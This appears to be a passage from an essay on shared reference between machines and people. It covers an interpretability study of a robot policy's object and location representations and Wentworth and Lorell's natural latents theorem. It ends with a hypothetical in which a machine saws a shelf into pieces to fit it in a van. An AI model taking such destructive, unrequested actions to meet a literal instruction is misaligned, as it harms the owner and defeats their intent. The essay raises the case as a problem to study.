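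In one example, an apple lies on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. In a second run, the fruits have swapped places and the instruction asks for the banana, so the target is on the left in both runs. When the researchers copy the early values for the word "banana" from the second run into the first, in place of those for "apple", the arm reaches right, to the banana. These values therefore specify which object to reach for, but not where it is.

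Deeper in the network, the values at other words in the instruction specify a location. The evidence comes from pairs of runs that had the same instruction but swapped fruits. Copying these values from one run to the other sent the arm to the other side.

The part of the network that plans movements gets most of this information from only one to three neighbouring layers. When two runs had different fruits as targets but the target was in the same place, copying all the values at any one of the planning part's connections from one run to the other changed the path by at most 0.022. By this stage, the network seems to have converted the object's name into a place to reach.

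To test whether this narrow channel is enough for whole tasks, the researchers trained a version of MolmoBot with only 3 of the usual 36 connections. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the full model.

This mechanism doesn't require the robot to have moved an object before selecting it by name. The networks started from models trained on pictures and text, so a word can be tied to the appearance of an object the robot has never handled. This fits the idea that the machine can tell more things apart.

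However, a place to reach is ambiguous in the same way as a pointing finger, because a spot on the lid of a closed jar is also a spot on the jar. The network may encode more than a spot, since the researchers allow that the location could take the form of a detailed movement plan. But they used only 13 pairs of separate objects in two positions, and examined only the start of each episode. A pair such as a jar and its own lid would better test whether these networks also represent where the requested object ends.

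### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask more generally when one learner can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's, whatever the other's concepts turn out to be. They note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so a baby must do most of the work of finding possible meanings before hearing the word. If different learners tend to find the same possible meanings, they can much more easily refer to the same object.

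A latent is a variable that a learner uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, watch a jar slide left or right. X₁ is what they see of the front of the glass and X₂ what they see of the back. They make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice's latent is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

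- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** either X₁ or X₂ is enough to work out the latent.

The direction in which the jar slides meets both conditions. Alice can infer it from either the front or the back of the glass, and once she knows it, the flicker of light on the front gives her no further information about the back.

The theorem is that Alice's natural latent, Λ_A, is a function of Bob's latent, Λ_B, as long as Bob's also satisfies mediation. Alice can work out Λ_A from X₁. Given Λ_B, X₂ provides no further information about X₁, and therefore none about Λ_A. But X₂ is enough to determine Λ_A, so Λ_B must already determine it. If H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known, then

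H(Λ_A | Λ_B) = H(Λ_A | Λ_B, X₂) ≤ H(Λ_A | X₂) = 0

Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each satisfies mediation. Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever latent Bob chooses, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine it on their own.

The result still holds approximately when the conditions are nearly met, so it can cover a jar and a lid that usually move together. Let X₁ be the direction in which the jar moves, X₂ the direction in which the lid moves, and Λ_A the jar's direction. If left and right are equally likely, Λ_A contains one bit of information. Suppose that in 1% of cases someone has taken off the lid and moves it the opposite way. The lid's direction then leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the jar's, so Bob's latent can leave at most that much. If this happens in 10% of cases, the limit rises to 0.47 bits, nearly half of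 the information in Λ_A, so a single variable may no longer describe both jar and lid well.

For the jar and its lid, the most important condition is that the learners make the same predictions. A robot that has only pushed jars predicts that the lid will always follow, while a person expects it to come off sometimes. The theorem doesn't cover that pair of observations until the robot has learned, perhaps from video, that the lid sometimes comes off. The theorem can still cover the front and back of the glass, because the robot and the person agree about those. The person's variable for how the glass moves is then a function of the robot's variables, even if the robot has no separate object for the glass.

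Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂. In the example, the division into the front and back of the glass was given, but choosing the division is a large part of the problem of referring to the same object. Sometimes no natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if the two observations share some feature that can be determined completely from either one alone, and are independent given that feature.

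A natural latent also doesn't have to correspond to a single object, because the theorem concerns which variables translate and doesn't determine how many objects there are. If two blocks move only when someone slides the tray beneath them, the tray's motion is a natural latent over the two blocks, just as the jar's direction is over the two sides of the glass.

Wentworth and Lorell's result shows that two learners who describe the same scene differently can sometimes calculate each other's variables, which may be all they need to work together. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the learners still have to work out which words refer to which latents. This is what remains of Quine's problem, and the result doesn't determine whether "gavagai" means a rabbit or a rabbit stage.

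### What has to stay in one piece

Suppose a person asks a machine to take a shelf to a new house. For months, they have both used the word "shelf" in the same way while dusting it, pointing at it and putting books on it. The shelf is too long for the van, so the machine saws it into four pieces and delivers them all. The machine correctly identified the material that the word referred to. In the partition model, the shelf is a union of small cells, and all of those cells arrived. But the union specifies only which cells belong to the shelf, not that they have to stay joined.

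If a person and a machine use a word the same way in everyday life, that is weak evidence that they agree about what must be kept whole, because everyday use seldom includes the actions that would reveal a difference. The same applies to values. Two parties can both want to protect a collection, a building or a forest, but disagree about whether it survives being divided up. A new tool can make this hidden disagreement matter in practice, even if neither party changes how they talk. Before giving a machine a saw, a person could ask which ways of taking a shelf apart it would count as moving the shelf, and which as destroying it.
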